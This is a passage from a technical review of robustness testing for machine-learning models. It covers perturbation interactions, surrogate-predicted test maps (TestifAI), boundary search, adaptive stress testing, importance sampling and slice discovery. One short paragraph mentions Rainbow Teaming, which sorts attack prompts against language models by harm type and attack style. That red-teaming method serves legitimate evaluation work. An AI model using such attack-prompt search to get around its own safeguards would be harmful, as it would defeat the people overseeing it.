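The corrected product can be wrong even when the perturbations don't make each other worse. In the first example, suppose a photograph fails under the combination only if it also fails under at least one of the perturbations alone. Accuracy under all three is then 70% if the same photographs fail each time, and 40% if different ones do. Accuracy below 40% means that some photographs fail under all three together but not under any one alone. A tester who keeps the result for each photograph can tell these cases apart.

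Some researchers add up the separate losses instead of multiplying. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) does this for language models given typos and the phrasing of non-native speakers. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) does it for text, video and sound, with perturbations that include dropped words and muted audio. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. If clean accuracy is 100% and two perturbations alone reduce it to 80% and 70%, adding the losses predicts a combined accuracy of 50%, while multiplying the accuracies predicts 56%. A measured accuracy of 53% is better than the first prediction but worse than the second, so researchers who claim an interaction need to state which method they used.

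Some interactions are too large for the choice to matter. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) estimates how much a robot's risk of failure would fall if alterations to its camera images were removed, when several are present at once. For a robot-control model called OpenVLA, with both the lighting and the camera view altered, restoring normal lighting lowers the risk by only 0.04 and restoring the view lowers it by 0.19, but restoring both lowers it by 0.86. So the altered lighting alone adds 0.67 to the risk and the altered view alone adds 0.82. These add up to 1.49, which is impossible for a probability. An engineer who fixed only one problem would see little improvement and might wrongly conclude that the problem was harmless.

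### A check for independence

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, suggest testing independence before relying on it. In a three-axis map, the tester runs the 15 single tests and the 75 two-way tests, then compares each two-way result with the product of its parts:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\text{two-way tests}} \frac{(\text{measured} - \text{predicted})^2}{\text{predicted}\,(1-\text{predicted})/N}$$

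*N* is the number of inputs per test. Each term is the square of the gap between predicted and measured accuracy, in standard errors. With 1,000 inputs and a prediction of 72%, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a measured accuracy of 69% adds about 4.5 to the total. If the perturbations are independent, the total should be around 75 and exceed 96 only 5% of the time. If the total is below 96, the tester can use products to predict the 125 three-way tests.

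One strong interaction can go unnoticed in this total. A single pair that is off by four standard errors, or almost six points, raises the expected total from 75 to only 91, so the tester should also look at the individual gaps. With very large samples, even small errors can make the total large. With 10,000 inputs and predictions around 72%, an error of one point in every pair would raise the total to about 450, although the products would still be accurate enough for most purposes.

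The calculation also treats the predictions as exact, although they come from measured accuracies, and assumes that the tests are statistically independent, which they aren't if the tester uses the same images for all of them. The cutoff of 96 is therefore only a rough guide.

### How TestifAI works

In their experiments, Arif and colleagues predict the results of tests not run without assuming independence. Their software, also called TestifAI, trains a *surrogate model*, which needs little compute and learns to make these predictions from completed tests.

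The user chooses the perturbations and their severities. TestifAI then runs every test with at most two perturbations, which is 91 of the 216 configurations on a three-axis map. For each input, it records the severities and whether the model was right or wrong. It then trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees, on these records to predict the 125 three-way results.

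It also tries to stop each test early by running the inputs in batches of 100 until the scores of several recent batches differ by less than half a percentage point. The published pseudocode scores each batch separately, and a score out of 100 moves in whole points, so the batches have to match exactly. Matches are more common when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, which may explain why early stopping helped some tasks much more than others. Batches can also match by chance, so the rule doesn't guarantee a margin of error the way a confidence interval with a fixed sample does.

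Once the map is complete, the user can get the average accuracy in any region by writing a logical condition. For example, "zoom above 2, or brightness at 5 and blur at 1" selects every configuration that fits either part. The average weights all configurations equally, however rarely their conditions occur in practice.

Arif and colleagues tested this on five tasks, and ran all 216 configurations for each one so that they could check the predictions.

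| Task | Model | Perturbations | Clean accuracy | Model runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | Brightness, zoom, motion blur | 98.4% | 73% |
| Small photographs | WideResNet | Noise, brightness, compression | 94.7% | 62% |
| Objects in driving scenes | YOLOv11 | Shift, scale, contrast | 82.2% | 73% |
| Traffic signs | CNN-SE | Darkening, video errors, blur | 97.6% | 83% |
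| Whether two questions mean the same | RoBERTa | Synonyms, typos, contractions | 91.2% | 58% |

Skipping the three-way tests saves 58% of the runs on every task. Any further savings come from early stopping, which saved no runs on the language task.

With four axes, the one- and two-way tests are only 13% of the map, so the method could skip the other 87%. Arif and colleagues tried four axes on each task, and the average error was similar to that with three. They also found that training on the one- and two-way tests gave more accurate predictions than training on the same number of tests drawn at random from the whole map.

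### How accurate the predictions are

Arif and colleagues report an aggregate error of less than 7%. For the small photographs and the question pairs, all 216 estimates were within five points of the true accuracy. Across all five tasks, more than 90% of estimates were within ten points.

These figures include the 91 configurations that TestifAI had already measured, where the error is close to zero. If the average over a whole map were off by seven points, the average over the 125 predicted configurations would be off by about 12. If 10% of a map's estimates were off by more than ten points, that would be about 21 configurations, nearly all of them three-way.

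Arif and colleagues divided each map into eight blocks of 27 configurations by splitting every axis into severities 0 to 2 and 3 to 5. The block where all three perturbations are at 3 or more is a stricter test, because the forest had no measured results from it. The largest error there was 0.109, or 10.9 percentage points. That is good for predictions made entirely from milder combinations, but it is above the headline figure of 7%, so that figure isn't a limit on the error in every region.

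The direction of the error matters for safety, because overestimating accuracy can hide a low-robustness region. The paper contradicts itself on this direction, defining the error as predicted minus true accuracy but calling a positive error pessimistic. The formula is the better guide, and under it a positive error is optimistic because the prediction was too high.

A random forest's predictions are also likely to be too optimistic, because it averages results from its training data and so can't predict an accuracy below the lowest in that data. In the example with single accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the lowest two-way accuracy under independence is 56%. If the forest were trained only on those single and two-way results, it couldn't predict the true three-way accuracy of 50.4%, but the simple product would. This limit matters less when some two-way tests already bring accuracy close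 to zero.

Arif and colleagues also gave the forest an advantage by choosing its settings based on how well they matched real three-way results. An ordinary user wouldn't have those results, because the method is meant to avoid running three-way tests.

### When three perturbations are needed to cause a failure

TestifAI assumes that one- and two-way tests reveal most of what happens when more perturbations combine. Missing inputs can easily break this assumption, because engineers often build in backups. Suppose a robot can find its position from its camera, its lidar or its GPS. It works as usual when any one or two of them fail, but if all three fail, it keeps driving and guesses its position.

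This robot passes every one- and two-way test, so the forest predicts that it will pass the three-way test too. The chi-squared check doesn't flag a problem, because every pair matches the product of its parts. A pairwise covering array can also miss the failure, because four tests are enough to cover every pair: one with everything working and three with two sensors missing. None of TestifAI's own experiments deleted a whole input, so they don't show how well it handles this kind of redundancy.

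A small average error can hide such a failure. If the forest is exactly right for 26 of the 27 configurations in a block and 50 points too high for the other, the block's average error is under two points.

Arif and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend running a few three-way tests when the tester suspects this kind of interaction. In their four-axis experiments, adding three-way results to the training data made the predictions more accurate. They leave it to future work to identify automatically which cases need such tests. A tester can start with inputs that can substitute for one another, as the robot's sensors do, and with configurations where the predicted accuracy is close to the threshold.

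Choosing the extra tests at random is less reliable. Twelve random three-way tests on a three-axis map would roughly show whether the forest's predictions are too optimistic on average, but they would have only a 57% chance of hitting a weak region of eight configurations.

### Screening out invalid inputs

Moderate perturbations that each leave an input readable can make it invalid when combined. TestifAI can estimate the quality of the inputs the same way it estimates accuracy. For images, it uses the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares features extracted by a neural network to measure how far a set of altered images has moved from the originals. For text, it uses BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the altered and original sentences.

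A second forest learns these scores from the one- and two-way tests and predicts the rest. The user can then add a quality limit to a query, so that it covers only configurations where the inputs are likely to be valid. The average error in the predicted score was close to zero for three of the tasks and about 0.1 for the digits and traffic signs.

In the driving scenes, inputs seemed valid up to a KID of about 0.06. Two configurations had the same total severity of 10, but the one that combined four perturbations had a KID of about 0.044 and the one that combined three had 0.088. Excluding configurations by total severity would therefore have treated a probably valid set of images the same as a probably invalid one.

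The scores can still mislead. Arif and colleagues found that some of the small photographs were easier to recognise than others with a better KID. One reason is that KID scores all the images in a configuration together, so it can't identify the unreadable ones. Arif and colleagues leave the choice of limit to people who know the application.

Neither score measures whether an input still contains the facts needed for an answer. A question about a dog's medicine dose can read almost as well without the dog's weight, so BERTScore may stay high after the weight is deleted.

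## How are weak regions found when the space is too large to cover?

Running every one- and two-way test, as TestifAI does, becomes impractical when there are many axes. With 20 axes and six severities each, there are 4,851 tests, which take almost 50 million model runs on 10,000 images. These tests can also miss failures that need three perturbations. Search methods save runs by using the results of earlier tests to choose later ones, and they differ in what they return.

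| Result | Example methods | What a tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary of a low-robustness region | Level-set estimation | Decide when to stop relying on the model |
| The most likely failure | Adaptive stress testing | Fix the failure that matters most |
| A varied collection of failures | DeepJanus, DeepHyperion | See how many different ways the model can fail |
| A group of inputs that people can describe | Slice Finder, Domino | Warn users, or collect more training data |

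### Boundaries

*Level-set estimation* finds where performance crosses a threshold, without measuring the rest of the map precisely. If the threshold is 75% and the method predicts 90% accuracy for a configuration whose true accuracy is 95%, the error doesn't matter, because both values are above the threshold.

Most versions use a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that gives a predicted accuracy for each untested configuration and a standard deviation for that prediction. The standard deviation is small near completed tests and grows with distance from them. The tester runs a few tests, fits the Gaussian process, scores every untested configuration, tests the one with the highest score, and repeats. A common score is the "straddle" rule from Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*:

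$$\text{score}(x) = 1.96\,\sigma(x) - |\hat f(x) - t|$$

Here *f̂* is the predicted accuracy, σ is its standard deviation and *t* is the threshold. A configuration scores highly if its prediction is uncertain and close to the threshold. A negative score means the threshold lies outside the prediction's 95% range.

Take the hospital model that loses its bedside monitor signal. Suppose a tester knows only that its accuracy is 94% with no outage and 60% after an hour, and can test at any multiple of ten minutes. In a simple Gaussian process, the prediction follows a straight line between neighbouring tests at *a* and *b*, and the standard deviation is

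$$\sigma(x) = 2\sqrt{\frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}}$$

percentage points. The 2 is an assumption about how quickly accuracy can change. These are the scores in each round, with the chosen test in bold:

| Minutes of lost signal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.0 | −2.9 | −2.9 | −2.2 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 3.1 | **3.1** | |
| 30 | **13.2** | | | |
| 40 | 10.6 | **5.8** | | |
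| 50 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | **0.8** |

Suppose accuracy is 76% at 30 minutes, 74% at 40, 78% at 20 and 66% at 50, tested in that order. The only remaining score is negative, so the search stops, having skipped only one test. Accuracy crosses 75% at about 35 minutes, rather than the 27 minutes suggested by a straight line from 20 to 60 minutes. Two rounds were enough to find this crossing, and the other two checked for crossings elsewhere.

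The savings in tests are larger with more axes. On a test function with two inputs, Bryan and colleagues needed 106 tests to put 99% of points on the correct side of the threshold, against 617 with random tests. When they instead chose each test only by how uncertain the point's side of the threshold was, they never reached 99%, because the tests stayed near the first piece of boundary they found.

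Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, tested three vehicle detectors on 7,481 driving photographs. They edited in fog, darkness, rain and snow at nine levels each, and looked for the conditions where a detector's F1 score fell below 0.65. A map with three axes has 729 configurations. Their method, ALONSO, chooses the test that should most reduce uncertainty over the whole map. If *p* is the estimated probability that a configuration meets the requirement, the total uncertainty is

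$$U = \sum_{\text{untested}} p\,(1-p)$$

In one worked example, the runner-up test would have removed more uncertainty about its own configuration than the chosen test did (0.19 against 0.15), but the chosen test removed more uncertainty about other configurations (0.26 against 0.18).

One comparison covered ten ways of choosing tests, each with the same number of tests and the same Gaussian process to fill in the map. On 9,120 decisions about conditions between the tested levels, ALONSO made 23 errors, random testing made 132, and following the boundary from one cell of the map to the next made about 187. Following the boundary works well on one axis, but with three axes it used 87% of its later tests to finish the cell it was in.

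Part of the improvement comes from the Gaussian process rather than the choice of tests. When Li and colleagues chose tests at random and gave each untested configuration the result of its nearest tested neighbour, 8.8% of the decisions were wrong. Fitting a Gaussian process to the same tests reduced this to 3.3%, and letting ALONSO choose the tests reduced it to under 0.2%. A tester who has already run random tests can therefore get a better map by fitting a Gaussian process to them, without running any more.

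ALONSO can still miss small weak regions. It stops after three rounds in a row in which no more than 10% of the map is uncertain, which took an average of 69 tests on the three-axis maps. In 188 of 190 runs, it misjudged no more than 5% of the failing configurations and no more than 5% of the passing ones. In each of the other two runs, it missed one failing configuration, out of six in one run and 13 in the other. Because ALONSO can stop with 72 configurations still uncertain, it can easily miss a low-robustness region of only six.

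Gaussian processes also assume that nearby configurations have similar results. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes that the usual approach needs a continuous response. Missing inputs can break this assumption, for example when software switches to a backup sensor after ten minutes. If the hospital model's accuracy had dropped to 60% at exactly ten minutes and then recovered, the search above would have missed it, because the score there was never positive.

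A boundary also applies only to the model it was found for, so a developer who replaces that model has to find the boundary again. When Li and colleagues used one detector's boundary to predict another's results, 34.5% of the decisions were wrong. At medium fog and the lowest light, the detector that performed best on clean inputs was the only one of the three to fall below the requirement.

### The most likely failure

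Almost any system will fail if conditions are bad enough, so a tester may want to find the failure that is most likely to happen. *Adaptive stress testing* does this for systems that run over time, such as vehicles. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe it as a game against the system. At each time step of a simulation, a learning program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error, and receives a reward:

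$$
\text{reward} =
\begin{cases}
R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\
-d & \text{if it ends without one} \\
\log p(x) & \text{at every other step}
\end{cases}
$$

*R_E* is a fixed bonus, *d* is how far the run was from failing, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of the chosen disturbance. Over many runs, the program learns which choices bring the system closer to failure, then searches for more probable ways to make it fail. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the most probable sequence that ends in failure earns the highest reward.

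The "most likely failure" depends on the tester's model of the disturbances. Suppose a robot crashes if its camera drops out for three steps in a row, or for two separate steps at bad moments. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a dropout, the first sequence has a probability of about one in a million and the second about one in 10,000, so the search returns the second. But if a camera that has dropped out has a 90% chance of staying out at the next step, the first sequence has a probability of 0.81% and the second is still at most one in 10,000, so the search would return the first. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, which describes most sensor outages poorly.

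They applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The learning program controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instructions to follow. It found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, while random simulation with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft, the learning program found cases in which the system told all three to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew of this problem, which is some evidence that the search finds real faults.

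The 18% comes from encounters that started in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the program then tried to cause one, so it isn't a failure rate. The simulation also overstated how likely some of the failures are. They required sudden, aggressive manoeuvres, and the simulation left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots less likely to fly that way.

The same approach can compare two versions of a system by rewarding disturbances that make one fail but not the other. In 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only its predecessor failed. A developer could use this comparison to look for new weaknesses after a model update, even if the update improves average performance.

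In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested software for self-driving trucks. They simulated a car cutting in front of a truck and added noise to the truck's estimate of the car's position. In 2,000 random runs, the truck never hit the car. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs.

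Those collisions tended to follow a similar pattern, and their noise was far less probable than the noise in collisions found by another method. The search also depended on its settings. In the tuning runs, two learning rates produced collisions in only 3% of cases, while most other settings produced them in over 90%. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that changing the learning algorithm uncovered more probable failures. The search therefore returns the most likely failure it has found, and a more likely one may exist.

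### Estimating a rare failure rate

To estimate how often a rare failure happens, a tester can use *importance sampling*. This deliberately tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then gives each result less weight to compensate:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]$$

*p* is the probability of the conditions in use, and *q* is their probability in the test.

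Suppose a robot loses its camera, lidar and GPS together on 0.1% of trips and crashes on half of those, so the crash rate is 0.05%. In 2,000 random simulated trips, a tester would expect one crash, with a standard error as large as the estimate. If the tester instead removes all three sensors on half the trips, about 500 of those 1,000 end in a crash. The tester weights each crash by the real rate of the triple failure divided by its rate in the test, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is then 500 × 0.002 / 2,000, which is still 0.05%, but the standard error is only about 0.002 percentage points.

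This works only if the test covers all the ways to fail. Suppose that, unknown to the tester, the robot also crashes whenever its GPS repeats an old position, which happens on 0.2% of trips. The true crash rate is then 0.25%. In the half of the test with no deliberate sensor loss, such trips come up only about twice on average, and there is roughly a one in seven chance that none do. If none do, the tester would report 0.05% with a very small standard error. If one does, it carries so much weight that it alone raises the estimate by 0.1 percentage points. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns of such uneven weights when the test distribution covers the failures poorly.

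The ideal test distribution would contain only failures, in proportion to how often they occur, but constructing it requires knowing where the failures are. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) therefore builds it gradually. It uses a Gaussian process first to explore probable conditions with uncertain outcomes, then to refine the failure boundaries found, and then to sample the likely failures inside them.

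Weak regions are harder to find when the space has many dimensions. *From Research to Practice* (2026) asked people who test self-driving systems about a related method, which reaches rare failures through a series of less rare events. The testers already used similar techniques but named the large number of scenario variables as a key limitation.

### Varied failures

A developer who fixes the single most likely failure may leave many others. *Quality-diversity search* looks for failures that differ from one another. DeepHyperion, which Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues introduced in 2021, works like this:

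1. The tester chooses features that describe the inputs, such as the thickness and slant of a handwritten digit, and divides their ranges to make a grid.
2. The program slightly alters an input it has already stored, runs the model on the result, and finds the grid cell where the new input belongs.
3. If the new input comes closer to making the model fail than the one already in that cell, it takes its place.
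4. The program repeats the last two steps until it runs out of time.

The finished grid shows which kinds of input can make the model fail. DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella introduced in 2020, instead collects pairs of very similar inputs, where the model handles one correctly and fails on the other. It favours pairs that differ from those already collected, so the collection covers different parts of the boundary between success and failure.

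*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) applied the grid idea to language models, sorting attack prompts by type of harm and style of attack. For missing information, a tester could sort requests by which fact is missing and how many messages the user sends. The airline agent might ask for a missing passenger name but guess a missing fee limit, and the grid would keep examples of both.

The choice of features limits what the search can reveal. If the tester leaves out the number of messages, failures that occur only in long conversations share a cell with other failures, and the program may discard them. A failure in a cell shows only that the model fails on at least one input of that kind. It might fail on 1% of such inputs or on 90%.

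To get varied collisions, Warner and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of sensor noise. In each round they kept the 30% of sequences that brought the truck closest to the car, retrained the model on them and generated more. The noise caused nine collisions in 300 runs, far fewer than adaptive stress testing did, but it was more varied and much more probable. By their calculation, four of the nine collisions were unavoidable because the truck would have needed to brake harder than it can. Faults in the planning software caused the other five, so a tester should separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones before asking developers for a fix.

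Search methods for language models often build a tree of altered questions. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) adds distracting material to a question and expands the versions on which the model does worst. *ProbeLLM* (2026) divides its search between versions that tend to produce failures and those it has rarely tried, and checks the model's replies against verified answers.

Verified answers matter because a search will also find prompts whose answers the grader marks wrongly. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly edits prompts to make models state unsupported claims, and acknowledges that the same language model can both guide the edits and grade the results. If that model wrongly marks some good answers as unsupported, the search will favour prompts that produce such answers. A second grader or a person should check the failures before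 anyone acts on them.

The failure rate among searched inputs can also mislead, because a better search would raise it without any change to the model. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) used an evolutionary search to generate about 400 altered versions of each of 827 images, and defined the failure rate as the share of these versions that cause an error. Such rates can help compare models under the same search, but they don't estimate how often a model fails in use.

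### Groups that people can describe

A list of individual failures may not show what the failures have in common. *Slice discovery* looks for a describable group of inputs, called a slice, on which the model does unusually badly. Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for data with named fields. It tries simple conditions such as "over 80", then combinations such as "over 80 and no lactate result". It compares the model's errors inside and outside each group, and keeps the group if the difference is large and statistically significant.

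Photographs don't have named fields. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a network that represents images and text in the same space. It clusters images that have similar content and similar errors, then finds the phrase closest to each cluster. The phrase may not describe the cause of the errors. If a cluster labelled "snow" actually consists of low-contrast photographs, collecting more pictures of snow wouldn't fix the problem.

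Both methods sort existing inputs. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, alter the inputs instead. They make many slightly different copies of each record, such as 100, and measure how far the prediction moves:

$$\text{volatility}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat y_{ik} - \hat y_i)^2}$$

*ŷ_i* is the prediction for the original record, and *ŷ_ik* is the prediction for its *k*th copy. If a customer's predicted chance of default is 20%, and half of the copies get 30% while the rest stay at 20%, the volatility is about 7 points. A small decision tree is then trained to predict volatility from the original fields. Each branch describes a group, such as customers with bills in a certain range.

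In a test on data from credit-card customers in Taiwan, XGBoost predicted defaults better than a neural network or a generalized linear model, but it was the most volatile under small changes to the numerical fields. When every record received the same amount of noise, the tree identified the size of one monthly bill as the main source of volatility. When records in crowded parts of the data received less noise, it identified the customer's repayment history instead. The choice of perturbation therefore affects which groups look unstable.

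High volatility is sometimes appropriate. A customer who has just missed a payment may really be a much greater risk, so the prediction should change sharply there. Prakash R and colleagues suggest checking whether the prediction moves in one direction or keeps reversing as a field increases, since repeated reversals are more likely to be a fault. The measure also doesn't account for whether predictions are correct, so a model that is consistently wrong about a group will look stable.

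A tester can adapt the method to missing inputs by deleting a field instead of adding noise. For the hospital model, the tree might show that predictions change most when the tester deletes the lactate result of patients with low blood pressure. The tester would then compare the predictions with those patients' actual outcomes to find out whether the deletion made the predictions worse.

### Confirming a group on fresh data

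Some discovered groups will look weak only by chance, like the false weak cells on a map. Slice discovery is especially prone to this because it compares so many groups. In 400 patient records with 20 yes-or-no fields, combining two fields at a time gives 760 groups, each with about 100 patients if the values are evenly spread. If the model's true accuracy is 90% in every group, then on average one or two groups will still score 80% or lower. It is also easy to think of a plausible reason for weakness in a group such as "women without a lactate result", which makes a chance result easier to believe.

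To confirm a group, the tester should write down its exact definition and measure the model's accuracy on new patients who fit it. Retesting the same patients with new noise isn't enough, because they may be unusually hard cases. If the search altered the inputs, the tester also has to apply the same changes to the new patients' inputs. Slice Finder's significance tests reduce false discoveries but don't replace testing on new patients.

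Sietzen and colleagues similarly took selected weaknesses that experts had found by hand in their 3D tool and checked them on other images and networks.

### Comparison with random sampling

A search method is worth using only if it beats random sampling with a similar amount of compute. The table shows the fairest comparisons from the studies above.

| Task | Random sampling | Search |
|---|---|---|
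| Find the boundary of a function with two inputs | 617 tests | 106 tests |
| Find a detector's boundary on three axes, with up to 128 tests | Succeeded in 58 of 190 runs | Succeeded in all 190 runs, after 67.5 tests on average |
| Find near mid-air collisions with equal computing time | None | Found more as computing time increased |
| Find truck collisions | None in 2,000 runs | 94.6% of 300 runs (stress testing) or nine of 300 (diffusion model), each after 1,000 training runs |

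The truck comparison leaves out the runs used for tuning. Warner and colleagues tried about 15 combinations of settings for adaptive stress testing, with 300 runs each, or roughly 4,500 runs. Many of these runs also found collisions, so the search was still much better at finding failures, but it used more runs in total than random sampling.

Slice discovery is harder to compare this way because it mostly reuses existing test results. Beyond those, it mainly needs fresh data. Perturbing every record 100 times, as Prakash R and colleagues did, takes 100 times as many model runs as an ordinary test.

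Random sampling works well when the low-robustness region is large. If the region covers a share *v* of the space, the chance that *n* random tests hit it at least once is 1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*. For a region covering 10% of the space, 29 tests give a 95% chance, whether there are three axes or 30. For a region covering 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. Search can find small regions with fewer tests if nearby results show that the model is close to failing, as when a truck almost hits a car. If the model shows no sign of trouble nearby, as with the robot that works normally until its third sensor fails, search has little information about where to test next.

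### What finding nothing proves

Random sampling has another advantage, which is that a result of zero failures has a clear meaning. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent random trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

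The 2,000 random truck runs without a collision therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below about 0.15%. That could still mean 1,500 collisions in a million such manoeuvres. With one collision, the limit would have been about 0.24%.

The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled from. For the truck, that means one type of manoeuvre with one model of sensor noise, so the limit doesn't cover fog or a dead sensor. Similarly, if a tester picks 300 configurations at random from a map and the model passes in all of them, the low-robustness region probably covers less than 1% of the map. That region could still account for much more than 1% of real use if its conditions are common.

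A search that finds nothing gives no such limit, because its tests aren't a random sample. Adaptive stress testing found no near collision in 82 of the 100 aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues point out that those encounters might have been safe, or the search might have missed a failure. Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate from deliberately chosen tests, because the probability of choosing each one is known. Even then, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that it is hard to say how much confidence an estimate from few simulations deserves.

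A tester can get both kinds of result by splitting the budget. With 3,000 runs, for example, the tester could use 2,000 to search for failures and 1,000 to test a random sample of the conditions expected in use. If the random sample contains no failures, the failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, whatever the search finds. If the developer then changes the model to fix the failures found by the search, this limit applies only to the old version, and the new one needs its own random sample.

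## Do weak regions found in tests predict failures in use, and how can those failures be prevented?

A simulated fog test is useful to a car maker only if models that do badly in it also do badly in real fog. Researchers check this by comparing the same models' results on artificially altered images and on real photographs.

### Synthetic and natural changes

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise and simulated weather. Others used unaltered images, including a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set and neighbouring video frames.

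A model with high clean accuracy usually does well on new photographs too, so a better model can look more robust without being so. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on the new images from clean accuracy. They used 78 models that developers had trained without any special method for robustness. *Effective robustness* is how far a model lies above the curve:

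$$\rho = \text{accuracy on new images} - \beta(\text{clean accuracy})$$

If ordinary models with 80% accuracy on clean images average 70% on the new images, a model that scores 80% on the clean images and 73% on the new ones has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

By this measure, robustness to synthetic changes often came with little or no robustness to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the main method that improved robustness to natural changes, but it didn't do so reliably. One network trained on images from 11,000 classes scored 2.1 points above the curve, while another trained on 300 million images scored 0.2 points below it.

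Effective robustness can also mislead when used alone. Networks trained to resist attacks were on average 6.7 points more accurate on the worst of several neighbouring video frames than predicted from their clean accuracy. However, the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary ResNet-50. They beat the prediction only because their low clean accuracy made it low.

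Most of the natural changes in this study weren't bad weather or broken cameras. A newly collected photograph might show an unusual chair in good light, and there is little reason to expect resistance to noise to help a model recognise it. The study is therefore strong evidence against using ImageNet-C as a general test of reliability, but weaker evidence about whether simulated fog predicts real fog. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks and other researchers replied that larger models and artificially altered training images did improve accuracy on some real changes, though no method helped with all of them.

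Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, using photographs altered with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 3 and photographs taken at night or in real rain, snow or fog. The table shows the correlation between the models' scores on the two kinds of image, where 1 is perfect.

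| Simulated change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. ImageNet-C's brightness perturbation was a poor match for night, which is less surprising because it makes photographs lighter, not darker. A tester who picks a perturbation by its name could easily pick the wrong one.

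Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions can reliably replace real images for comparing models. The average correlation gives this some support, though it probably arises partly because better models do better on everything. It doesn't show that a boundary on a robustness map is in the right place. If real fog lowered every model's score by 20 points more than simulated fog did, the correlation would be perfect, but a threshold set in simulation would let cars drive in fog they can't handle.

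### Predicting which images will fail

Synthetic tests can also help a tester decide which inputs to try under real conditions. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that others had displayed on a screen or printed, then photographed again with various lighting and camera settings. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the photographs it had classified correctly, applied nine corruptions at two severities each, and ranked the photographs by the average probability that the classifier assigned to the right answer across the corruptions.

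Testing only the riskiest 20% of photographs would find 20% of the failures if the ranking were no better than chance. These are the shares it found in the milder recapture conditions:

| How the photographs were ranked | Failures found, screen | Failures found, print |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the clean photograph | 58% | 36% |
| Average over natural-looking transformations | 60% | 37% |
| Average over corruptions | 67% | 45% |

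The corruptions added about nine points to what a tester could learn from the model's confidence on clean photographs alone. When Wei and colleagues gave each photograph the corruption scores of another photograph from the same class, the ranking got worse, so the scores carry information about the particular image. The method still missed more than half of the failures on prints, so it can help testers decide which physical tests to run first but can't replace them. The recaptures are also photographs of photographs, which may differ from what a camera captures when facing a wet road.

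### Comparing a map with real outages

These results don't show how well simulated missing inputs predict real failures. Missing inputs are in one way easier to simulate than fog, because a blood test deleted by a tester can look to the model exactly like one that nobody ordered. But the simulation can still be wrong about which inputs go missing together, for how long, and for which patients. For example, when the two-test clinic's laboratory broke down, the blanks looked the same as before but were no longer a sign that a patient was healthy.

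An operator can check for such differences by comparing the map with logs, much as SensorFault-Bench recommends checking forecasters against recorded faults. Suppose the hospital's map gives 78% accuracy after 20 minutes without the bedside monitor, but in real outages of that length the model classified 120 of 200 patients correctly, or 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 67%. The map's figure is well outside that range. Perhaps the real outages happened mostly during ward transfers, when other readings went missing too. The tester could then copy the full pattern of missing readings from the logs onto complete records and see whether accuracy falls to about 60%. If it does, the map lacked an axis for the other missing readings. If it doesn't, the patients in the outages may have differed from those in the test records.

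### Frequency and harm

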